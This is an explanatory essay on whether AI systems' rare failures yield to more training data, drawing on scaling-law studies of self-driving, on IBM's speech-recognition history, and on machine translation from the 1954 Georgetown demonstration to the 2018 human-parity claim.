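# Will the remaining hard cases yield to more data? The record in translation, speech, radiology and driving

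## What does it mean to say that remaining hard cases will yield to more data?

Most modern AI systems learn from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. A translation system learns from texts that people have already translated, and a driving system learns from recordings of driving. These systems soon handle ordinary inputs but keep failing on others, the hard cases. Developers have predicted for decades that more examples would fix these failures, and sceptics have predicted that they would not.

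Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. He wrote that safe unsupervised self-driving, in which nobody in the car has to watch the road, needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*). By then, owners had covered about 7 billion miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which they had to supervise, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026).

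### The parts of the claim

The forecast has five parts: the failures that remain, the resource that will remove them, the amount of it, the date, and the conditions of use. Musk specified only the resource, which is miles of driving data, and the amount, which is about 10 billion miles, though Electrek notes that he had earlier said 6 billion. He did not say which failures remained or how rare they had to become before he would call the driving safe, and he gave no date or conditions. CleanTechnica asked whether the figure covers snow or low sun that blinds the cameras, whether miles under the much weaker software of 2024 count, and whether Tesla, rather than the owner, will accept liability for a crash once the total reaches 10 billion.

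Read strictly, "needed" means that Tesla cannot reach safe unsupervised driving with fewer than 10 billion miles, but it does not promise that 10 billion will be enough. Many people heard that promise anyway, as shown by the headline of Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*, an article about the fleet passing the figure with no unsupervised version in sight. The strict reading is fairer to Musk's words, but it leaves very little in the forecast that could turn out false.

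Conditions matter because a system can be reliable in one setting and poor in another. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may work, such as places, speeds and weather, its operating domain. Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, has a narrow one. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), the service ran in six US metropolitan areas in October 2026, mostly in small parts of them, on low-speed routes that largely avoided highways.

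A related idea is distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. One example is a self-driving car trained mostly in California that drives into a snowstorm. Speech researchers ran into the problem when they used text from the web to train recognisers on which words tend to follow which. The text was plentiful, but it was written rather than spoken, mostly in English, and not organised by subject. Ignoring these mismatches can make recognition much worse, according to *Language Modelling for Multilingual Speech Translation*.

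### Why the common cases come first

A learning system is a large formula with adjustable numbers. During training, the system produces an answer for each example, such as a recorded sentence. A program compares that answer with the correct one and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A situation that appears in ten thousand examples causes ten thousand of these shifts, while one that appears once causes a single shift, which later examples may well undo. The system therefore learns frequent situations first. It can still get a rare one right if it resembles something common, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how often that happens.

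An experiment by an IBM speech group in the 1970s shows the usual pattern, in which the first data bring most of the improvement. The group replaced the hand-set values in its recogniser with values that a program estimated from recordings. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (Church and Mercer, 1993) gives the results. With values that two members of the group had prepared by hand over several weeks, the recogniser was so slow that it got through only 10 of the 100 test sentences, and it got 2 of those right. After training on 200 sentences it got 77 of 100 right, after 400 it got 80, and after 1,070 it got 83. The last 870 training sentences added six points, which on a test of 100 sentences could be chance.

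The cases that remain after the early gains are mostly in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that driving has a thousand kinds of odd event, each happening once in a billion miles. Together they happen once every million miles, so a fleet that drives 10 million miles a day would encounter about ten a day. Yet 10 billion miles of data would contain only about ten examples of each kind, and an event that happens once in 100 billion miles would probably be missing.

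Average accuracy can rise while a system gets no better at rare inputs. Suppose that nine inputs in ten are common and one in ten is rare, and that a system gets 5% of the common ones wrong and half of the rare ones. Its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. If more data cuts the error on common inputs to 0.5% and leaves the error on rare ones unchanged, overall error falls to 5.45%. The rise in accuracy from 90.5% to about 94.5% looks like steady progress, but the system still fails on half of the rare inputs, which now account for more than nine failures in ten, up from about half. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, make a similar point about neural networks, which "work surprisingly well most of the time, but sometimes they work surprisingly badly".

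Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold, as in going from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress there was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, he said, and every further nine takes about the same amount of work. He loosely estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more remaining. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and it concerns work rather than data. The outlook for how much data each nine takes is less encouraging.

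A number of nines means little without a unit. In the same interview, Patel put the human rate at about one driving mistake every 400,000 miles. That is a 99.99975% success rate per mile, which is between five and six nines. The same driver's success rate per ten-mile trip is 99.9975%, which is one nine fewer. Musk has said that it is "easy to get to 99%" and then very hard to solve the long tail, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There* reports, but he did not say what the 99% measures.

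### Three things that people call "more data"

More data can mean further examples from the same source in the same proportions, such as another billion miles of ordinary driving. Rare situations are then as rare in the new data as in the old. The supply can also run out. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer scientist Alexei Efros thinks this has already happened with text, though he sees plenty left in images, video and touch data for robots.

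Another is targeted examples, where the builders find out where the system fails and then collect or manufacture examples of those situations. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers driving models called Alpamayo with the stated aim of breaking the "long-tail data bottleneck" through shared datasets, digital reconstructions of real scenes and simulation. A few hundred scenes of an overturned lorry may help a car handle one better than a billion miles of clear highway would. But somebody has to know about the failure first, and the long tail consists largely of situations nobody has thought of.

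People also say "more data" when the method changed, because the new method could learn from data that the old one could not use. After the plateau at IBM, the group replaced its elaborate hand-written rules for cutting sound into segments with a program that learned that step from recordings too. Church and Mercer report that by the summer of 1977 the system got 95% of sentences right, against 73% for the same system with the hand-written rules. In *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), the British speech researcher Roger Moore extended the trend of a recogniser of the time and found that error near zero would take up to 10 million hours of recorded speech, about a hundred human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope".

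Predicting that hard cases will yield to more of the same data is quite different from predicting that they will yield to targeted data or a new method. Anyone with money can plan to buy more of the same data, but collecting targeted data requires knowing where the system fails, and a new method requires an invention, which nobody can schedule.

### Four tests and three verdicts

Four questions settle how well a forecast of this kind did:

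1. Performance: did the system reach the level that the forecaster stated?
2. Date: did it do so by the stated date?
3. Conditions: did it do so in the stated conditions?
4. Cause: was data the main reason?

A forecast that passes all four tests counts as delivered. It counts as partly delivered if the performance came late, in narrower conditions, or mainly for some reason other than data, and as not delivered if the performance did not come. If the forecaster named no date, the date test does not apply and the verdict covers only the record so far. A forecast whose date is still in the future gets no verdict. For sceptics' forecasts, the tests are whether the failure persisted for as long as they said, in the conditions they named, and for the reason they gave.

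A forecast can be specific enough to check in this way. In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell set a target for speech research that the US defence research agency ARPA was about to fund. By 1976, a system should handle about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. The group gave this a moderate chance. In 1976 HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, handled 1,011 words with 5% error, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. It met the target for performance, date and conditions. The result would not have confirmed a forecast that more data would bring success, since HARPY succeeded mainly because it could quickly search a compact map of the permitted sentences, but the group had made no such forecast.

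Cause is the hardest of the four to settle. The others require only the forecast and a record of what happened. Settling cause requires knowing how the old method would have done with the new data, and how the new method would have done with the old data. Companies rarely run that comparison and even more rarely publish it, and meanwhile data, methods and hardware change together. Dmitri Dolgov of the driverless-car company Waymo told the venture firm a16z that the AI, the sensors and the computers had all changed drastically since his field's early years. IBM's speech researchers had more computing power than anyone else and, more importantly, more training data, according to *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* in Issues in Science and Technology.

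Even a perfect experiment might not show how much of an improvement came from data and how much from method. Suppose an old method has 20% error on a small dataset and 18% on a large one, while a new method has 20% and 5%. More data alone removes 2 points of error, the new method alone removes none, and the two together remove 15. There is no single correct way to divide those 15 points between data and method, so judgements about cause are matters of degree, and some will be contestable.

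### Doing a task and doing a whole job

A task is a bounded piece of work that can be scored, such as transcribing a recording or driving a given route. A job combines tasks with the work of noticing which task a situation calls for, handling exceptions, and answering for the result. Forecasters easily confuse the two, but a system can pass the performance test on a task and fail it on the job.

Part of the gap arises because small error rates add up over many steps. IBM's 1977 recogniser got 99.4% of words right but only 95% of sentences, because one wrong word spoils a sentence. A job of 100 steps, each with 99% success, would come out right only 37% of the time if the failures were independent and nobody caught them. In practice people do catch them, which means that a person is still doing part of the job. Karpathy told Patel he suspects this is true of driverless cars, with remote staff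 helping more than passengers realise, though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's operation. He will consider self-driving finished when people no longer need a driving licence, so a car that completes a trip alone has done a task but not the whole job.

### Where the belief came from

The belief that more data will resolve the remaining hard cases took shape in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories argued that recognisers would stay very limited unless they understood speech about as well as a native speaker, and the ARPA projects of the 1970s tried to build in knowledge of language. IBM's group, which started in 1972, relied on data instead. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's mandate as "There's no data like more data", a saying that KubeDojo traces to a 1985 talk by Robert Mercer, one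 of its members. In one experiment that supported this approach, the group deleted the pronunciation dictionary and had the system treat every word as if people spoke it letter by letter, so that "through" became "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh". After training, this version still got 43% of sentences right, against 35% for the original that experts had tuned by hand.

According to Green (2026) in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of Li's history of the period, IBM also had a commercial reason for taking up methods that needed large amounts of data before enough data existed. It wanted, in part, to create demand for more powerful computers. This data-driven approach later spread to the rest of language technology. In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, wrote in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data invariably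 beat more elaborate models with less.

Machine translation, speech recognition, radiology and driving make a useful comparison because builders brought much the same belief in more data to very different fields. A bad translation usually just confuses a reader, but failing to detect a tumour or a pedestrian can lead to a death. Translators had produced decades of usable text before anyone thought of training on it, whereas a carmaker has to put cars on the road to get its data. Speech researchers have long scored their systems on shared public tests, while driving companies mostly choose their own figures.

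## How much more data does it take to remove a rare failure?

IBM's recogniser gained most from its first 200 training sentences and very little from its last 870. Much larger systems have since shown the same flattening, and it is regular enough that a short formula, the power law, describes many of their learning curves:

error = a × N^(-b)

Under a power law, the error is aN^(−b), where N is the number of training examples, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by a given factor removes the same share of the remaining error, however much data there was to begin with. Halving the error requires (new N / old N)^b to equal 2, so it takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. Cutting the error tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, takes 10^(1/b) times as much. If b is 0.5, as simple statistical theory often predicts, halving the error takes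 4 times as much data and adding a nine takes 100 times as much.

### Measured curves and their floors

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad measurement of such curves, at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They trained neural networks on random subsets of the same dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and used larger networks for larger subsets. The error followed a power law in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, but b was usually between 0.07 and 0.35. The table gives four of their values for b and the extra data that each implies for a given reduction in error.

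| What counts as an error | b | Data to halve it | Data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word or piece of a word, German to English translation | 0.128 | 225 times | 65 million times |
| Wrong character, speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| Wrong first guess at what a picture shows | 0.309 | 9 times | 1,700 times |
| Right answer missing from the first five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times | 110 times |

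The right-hand column is an extrapolation, not a forecast, since the datasets spanned only a factor of 100 to 1,000 in size. Roger Moore extrapolated in a similar way to estimate the recordings that speech recognition would need. The last two rows come from the same networks and the same pictures, and differ only in the standard for a correct answer. So the amount of data needed for progress depends heavily on which error a forecaster has in mind.

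Better network designs lowered the whole curve in these experiments but did not make it steeper. Two very different speech networks, for example, had the same b. When b is small, a better design can still replace a lot of data. At the translation value of 0.128, a design that removes 20% of the errors does as much as multiplying the data by almost six.

A power law on its own would let error fall towards zero. Hestness and colleagues expected real curves to flatten out above zero, because some inputs are ambiguous and some of the "correct" answers in any dataset are wrong. The formula then gains a constant, the irreducible error or floor:

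error = a × N^(-b) + floor

Suppose a system has 10% error, the floor is 4%, and b is 0.3. Without the floor, getting to 5% would take about 10 times the data. With the floor, the error that data can remove has to shrink from 6 points to 1, which takes about 390 times the data, and no amount of data gets the system to 3%.

An error curve can go flat because the network is too small, even if the problem itself allows further improvement. In the Baidu speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving.

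### What driving experiments have measured

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and at CASIA, the automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They collected about 4 million demonstrations, or roughly 30,000 hours of human driving, and trained a model to imitate the drivers, using anything from 10,000 demonstrations to the full set. Their open-loop test measured the average distance between the path that the model planned for the next six seconds and the path that the human driver actually took. After rescaling, this path error fitted

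path error = 0.6833 × N^(-0.188)

With b at 0.188, halving the path error takes about 40 times the data. Starting from 30,000 hours, the next halving would need about 1.2 million hours, and a tenfold cut more than 6 billion. If Tesla's errors followed the same curve, which is only a supposition, going from 7 to 10 billion miles would remove about 6.5% of them.

Path error doesn't measure how often a car crashes. A car can drive safely half a metre to the left of the human's path and still have a path error, and it can follow that path almost perfectly but kill somebody by braking a second late.

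Zheng and colleagues therefore also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model drove through 100 scenes rebuilt in 3D from recordings. The power law did not hold there. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suspect that small differences in path stop mattering for safety in most situations, and that a better mix of data would help more than a larger amount. They also warn that limits in the 3D reconstruction kept them from fully aligning the closed-loop test with the open-loop one, so some of the disagreement between the two may come from the tests rather than from the driving.

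*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at NVIDIA, found a similar split. The researchers doubled the training data step by step from 16 hours to 8,192. The formula that best fitted the overall open-loop error included a floor, a level below which more data would not reduce the error. According to that fit, cutting the 8,192-hour model's error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000 and by 5% about 273,000. By my arithmetic from the fitted values, only about 7% of the remaining error lay above the floor, so no amount of extra data would cut it by 10%.

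Extrapolations in the same study mostly underestimated how much data would be needed. A formula fitted to the runs up to 2,048 hours predicted that one level of accuracy would take about 4,800 hours, but it took 8,192. A model with a larger image-processing network matched the smaller model's best result with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data, so at least part of the apparent floor was due to the smaller model.

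In the NVIDIA group's easy closed-loop test, the car had to keep to its lane on a simulated highway with little traffic. The mean distance between failures, or how far the car drove on average before leaving the drivable area, rose until the model had 256 hours of data and then stayed at around 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither a larger planning network nor training images altered to narrow the gap between real and simulated scenes changed the plateau.

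Naumann and colleagues attribute part of this to how imitation learning works. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting back there. A model that drifts slightly is soon in a position its training data hardly cover, where it makes a worse mistake. The model's own driving causes this distribution shift, and more hours of good human driving do little to fix it.

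Waymo's researchers got a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 55 times as much as the NVIDIA study. They tested a series of models in a simulator with other road users and counted the scenes in which the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. These failures fell steadily as the training runs grew, and the decline fitted a power law plus a floor.

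The result does not show how much more data a given improvement takes, because model size and training computation grew as well. The researchers caution that their range is too narrow to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law. They also cannot tell whether the floor reflects behaviour that nobody could predict or the limits of their dataset and inputs. Their model had an easier task than the other two in one respect, because it received a prepared description of lanes, traffic lights and nearby road users rather than raw camera images.

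The most recent of these studies, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of training a driving model. The first model learned to imitate drivers in up to about 80,000 short scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and the improvement in its closed-loop results flattened out after about 20,000 scenes. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and adjusts itself to earn more reward for good outcomes. With no more than 10,000 scenes, it collided and left the road much less often than the first.

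The group also examined what the models represented internally about nearby vehicles. More data helped the imitating model disregard distant vehicles, but the model still did not reliably pick out vehicles that were about to become relevant. In scenes that ended in a collision, its internal signal for the area around the car typically became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar delay, though it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine.

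I take the Li Auto, NVIDIA and 2026 results as fair evidence that adding more data on ordinary driving soon stops improving imitation models in closed-loop tests, at least with the modest models these groups used. Waymo's result is the main reason not to treat this as a general rule. None of the four curves shows how much data it takes to remove a particular rare failure, because they all measure averages over many scenes.

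### Indiscriminate and targeted data

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of recordings, the car was keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time, turning 5.2% and changing lanes 3%. Doubling such a dataset would mostly add more lane keeping.

Extra data eventually brought little improvement in tests of NVIDIA's later and much larger Alpamayo-R1 model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the path error of a 500-million-parameter version from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but increasing it to 2 million segments only cut the error to 0.874. However, every run used the same number of training steps, so with more data the model saw each segment less often. Longer training might have got more out of the extra segments.

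Zheng and colleagues instead added examples of two kinds of situation that their model handled badly, while holding the total at 2 million demonstrations. Judging by the labels, one kind involves changing lanes to leave for a side road, and the other involves joining a main road from a side road. They describe the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the examples, but the first step was an increase of 45% for one kind and 131% for the other. After that step, path error in the two kinds fell by 9.7% and 16.9%. With about four times the original examples, it was 32.9% and 22.8% below its original level.

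Targeting saves a lot of data. For the first kind, the 32.9% improvement took fewer than 17,000 extra examples. If error there had followed the overall curve, the same improvement would have required growing the whole dataset about eightfold, or adding some 15 million demonstrations. But the targeted curves were not much steeper than the general one. Fitting a power law to their start and end points gives a b of roughly 0.2 to 0.27, against 0.188 for the general curve. Targeting needs little data mainly because there are few examples to begin with, so even quadrupling them adds few. This was also an open-loop result, so it doesn't directly measure crashes.

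Builders can also choose data systematically. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a pool of driving clips into groups, for example by city, and used small trial runs to estimate how quickly each group would stop helping. They then added clips one at a time from whichever group promised the largest gain. The resulting model used 42% fewer clips and matched the score of one trained on the full dataset. This is a good way to save money on data a company already has, but it cannot select a situation that nobody has recorded.

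Synthetic data may partly fill that gap. Rare events are often recorded only by a single dashboard camera, and that footage is of little use for training a car with six cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing camera views. In the paper's tests, the driving model Alpamayo-R1 collided in 58.8% of simulated runs involving rare situations such as work zones and unusual vehicles. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples reduced this to 11.1%, and adding rare-event examples, whether real or generated, reduced it to zero.

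The percentages suggest a test of only about 18 runs, so the step from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions. Adding more rare events from Waymo raised the rate back to 5.6%, or one collision. The generated views seem to have worked about as well as real ones. The test is far too small to show that the rare-event examples beat the random ones, which had already produced most of the improvement.

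### The cases that no dataset contains

However well a company chooses its data, its cars will meet things the data didn't include. How often this happens depends on how quickly frequency falls from common events to rare ones. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) worked out this relationship for a very simple learner, which memorises every case it has seen and fails on all others.

We can model the frequency of the i-th most common kind of case as proportional to i^(-s), with s above 1. Word frequencies in text roughly follow a pattern like this. The larger s is, the faster frequency falls with rank.

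After N examples, the learner has probably met the kinds with a frequency well above 1/N and missed most of those well below it. The boundary is where i^(-s) is about 1/N, which is at rank N^(1/s). The share of inputs that are still new to the learner is the combined frequency of all the kinds beyond that rank. Adding up i^(-s) from a rank r onwards gives something proportional to r^(1-s), and putting N^(1/s) in place of r gives

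share never seen ≈ constant × N^(-(1-1/s))

This is another power law, with b equal to 1 - 1/s. If s is 1.5, b is one third, so cutting unseen cases tenfold takes 10^3, or 1,000, times as much data. About 1% of inputs are still new after a million examples, and about 0.1% after a billion. If s is 1.1, b is one eleventh, so the same cut takes 10^11, or 100 billion, times as much data. Roughly a third of inputs are still new after a million examples, and roughly a sixth after a billion.

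A builder can't easily tell which value of s applies, because the evidence comes from the cases already seen. An s of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from 1.5 in a dataset, but the difference determines whether removing rare failures with more data would be expensive or hopeless.

This calculation is pessimistic because of two assumptions. The first is that there is no limit to the number of rare kinds of case. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, more data would quickly solve the problem. After 1,000 examples, 37% of inputs would be of a kind not seen before, but after 10,000, fewer than 0.005% would be.

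The other assumption is that the learner cannot generalise, but real models can. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds of situation from the training data, one of them steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations of other situations, the model did noticeably worse on the missing kinds than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on the similar situations. It had seen fast driving and slow steering around obstacles, and it could combine them.

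*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) is a theoretical study of data built up in layers from hidden rules, much as grammar builds sentences. A learner that can infer the rules may show little progress for a long time, then improve steeply once it has enough data to detect them. A flat stretch in a learning curve is therefore weak evidence that more data will never help, but it is also no reason to expect steep improvement at any particular point.

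An optimist can add that a driver needs only a few responses, such as slowing down, stopping or steering around, however many strange things are on the road. I find this fairly persuasive for objects that the car detects clearly and early. The argument is much weaker when the car detects the danger a second before impact, as in the collisions that Jeon and colleagues studied.

### Karpathy's constant work per nine

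Karpathy's rule that every nine takes about the same amount of work sounds far more hopeful than any of these curves, but he did not mean it as good news when he gave it to Patel in October 2025. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. He now attributes the long wait since then to the further nines, in a field where failures are too serious to tolerate.

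The rule is about work, and a team can work on things other than the size of its dataset. If more data were the only way to add a nine, the rule would be badly wrong, because at Li Auto's b of 0.188 each nine would take about 210,000 times as much data as the one before.

Targeted collection can make both statements true if the frequencies of failures fall off fast enough. Suppose engineers fix one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and every fix takes the same effort. If each kind is 20% rarer than the one before, every ten fixes remove about 90% of the remaining failures, which adds another nine of reliability. In Hutter's model, the amount of data collected indiscriminately would still have to grow about tenfold per nine in this case.

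Targeting helps less with the heavier tail from the earlier calculation, where s is 1.5. Engineers would have to fix 100 times as many kinds of failure for each additional nine of reliability. That is better than collecting 1,000 times as much data, but the work is still far from constant.

Simulation can also reduce the work. Once engineers have recorded or imagined a dangerous situation, they can vary it thousands of times for the price of computing, and a model can practise escaping from trouble that human drivers rarely face. This is probably why reinforcement learning did so well with so few scenes in the study by Jeon and colleagues.

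A new method can remove many kinds of failure at once. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that existing driving models learn too little from each recording because they are trained only to predict the driver's action. It proposes training the model to predict how the scene will develop as well, which is meant to make extra data more valuable. If every nine came with an improvement of this kind, the work per nine could stay constant for a long time, but the rule would then depend on a steady supply of new methods.

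Failures get harder to find with each added nine of reliability, because each nine makes them ten times rarer. A fleet that meets a failure ten times a day will meet one every ten days after two more nines. Showing that a fix worked takes many more miles than finding the fault. To gain each nine in the same amount of time, the fleet would have to drive ten times as far as it did for the previous one.

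## Did machine translation's hard cases yield to more text?

Forecasts about machine translation predate learning curves. In New York on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), the computer held 250 Russian words with their English equivalents and six rules, and it translated more than sixty sentences.

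The rules used number tags attached to words. Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, so the linguists gave *gyeneral* tag 21 and *mayor* tag 110. Whenever the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule translated the Russian word *o* as "about" or "of" depending on the tag of the word before it.

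Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins pieced together a list of 65, many of them variations on one pattern, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Alcohol is produced out of potatoes". The linguists had written the sentences themselves and then worked out rules to handle them, so the test included nothing unfamiliar.

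Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" computer translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. Some newspapers left out his caveats. The *Christian Science Monitor*, according to Hutchins, reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years.

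Dostert meant to get there by adding rules and dictionaries, one dictionary for each technical field. He thought that roughly 100 rules might cover scientific and technical writing. His forecast was not about data, because his machine would not learn from translated texts. But like later forecasts about data, it assumed that adding more of what had worked on the easy cases would solve the rest.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

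The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began surveying the prospects for machine translation at MIT in 1951. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought fully automatic translation of high accuracy was "out of the question in the near future". In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) went much further and used one short passage to argue that it was not feasible. In the passage, Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and the passage ends with John very happy.

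"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have a different word for each. A reader immediately understands that it means the enclosure here. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

Bar-Hillel was arguing against the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel said this works only for readers who already know things about the world. In his example, they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. He used a second pair of sentences to show how little the neighbouring words may help. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the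 second.

Colleagues asked why engineers could not give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they infer most of them when needed. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows, without having memorised it, that the room contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a human would.

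Bar-Hillel did not know how common such sentences were, and he granted that a whole article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they turned up sometimes, anyone promising the quality of a qualified translator would have to pay a person to check the output.

Bar-Hillel also criticized measuring progress by the share of the problem already solved, which he called the "80% fallacy". He argued that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". This is more pessimistic than Karpathy's rule that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. Bar-Hillel still thought commercial translation done partly by machine was attainable in the near future, and he made that case in a section of Bar-Hillel (1960), *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which his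 argument was an appendix.

### The ALPAC report

Dostert's deadline passed in 1959. The US government then asked a committee to review the field, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who would soon be just as sceptical about speech recognition. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human ones and cost more.

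ALPAC cited a comprehension test in which readers of uncorrected machine output in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed samples from four recent systems. One system printed both meanings of a Russian word, "onion/bow", in a list of plants. The 1954 sentences were easier to read than any of the four samples, and ALPAC called such early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

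Pierce's committee thought a sudden breakthrough in machine translation very unlikely, but it did not call machine translation impossible, and it recommended continued research for the sake of science. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the committee's report nevertheless ended substantial US funding for about twenty years.

### Learning from translated text

The IBM speech group, whose recognisers had learned from recordings, turned to translation in the late 1980s. It used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Such a statistical translation system starts without a dictionary. It goes through pairs of matching sentences and at first treats every French word in a pair as an equally likely translation of every English word in it. Because *maison* often appears opposite "house", and only occasionally opposite "the" without "house", the program raises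 the probability that *maison* translates "house", recalculates the other probabilities, and repeats until they settle.

A second component, a language model, estimates which sequences of English words are likely. It learns from English text alone, which is far more plentiful. To translate, the system searches for the English sentence with the best combined score from both components.

Neural translation, which replaced this method in the mid-2010s, uses one network that reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. Both methods partly get around Bar-Hillel's objection. If the training text often mentions toys near playpens, the system can choose the right word for "pen" without information about the size of anything. Both have trouble with sentences unlike anything in the training text, or in which the obvious association is the wrong one.

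In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured how both methods respond to more text. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on about 0.4 million to 385.7 million words, doubling the amount each time. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

With the smallest amount of text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical one 16.4. The neural output had nothing to do with the input. With two to four times as much text, the neural system got a few key words right, and from about 6 million words its translations became respectable. It overtook the statistical system at about 24 million words and scored 31.1 on the full set, against roughly 28.5 for the statistical system. Giving the statistical system a language model trained on much more Spanish text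 raised its score to 30.4, so untranslated text closed most of the gap.

This is good evidence for the optimists' general idea, with two limits. The neural method needed millions of translated words before it worked, and most of the world's languages have far less than that. The gains from more text also shrink as the amount of text grows. If Baidu's learning curve for German to English also held for Koehn and Knowles's Spanish system, halving that system's error would take about 87 billion translated words.

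### The 2018 parity claim

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its neural system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, a claim the company had already made for speech transcription. Bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, and the team defined parity as no significant difference between the system's average score and that of professional human translations. The system met this standard on a public set of news sentences from 2017.

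Two groups soon retested the system's output. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare it with the human version. The translators clearly preferred the human version for accuracy when they saw whole documents, but not when they saw single sentences. A sentence that looks fine alone may call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did, or give a person the wrong pronoun.

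Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had themselves been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and closer in structure to the language it came from. On the half originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also told the human and machine versions apart more reliably than amateurs did.

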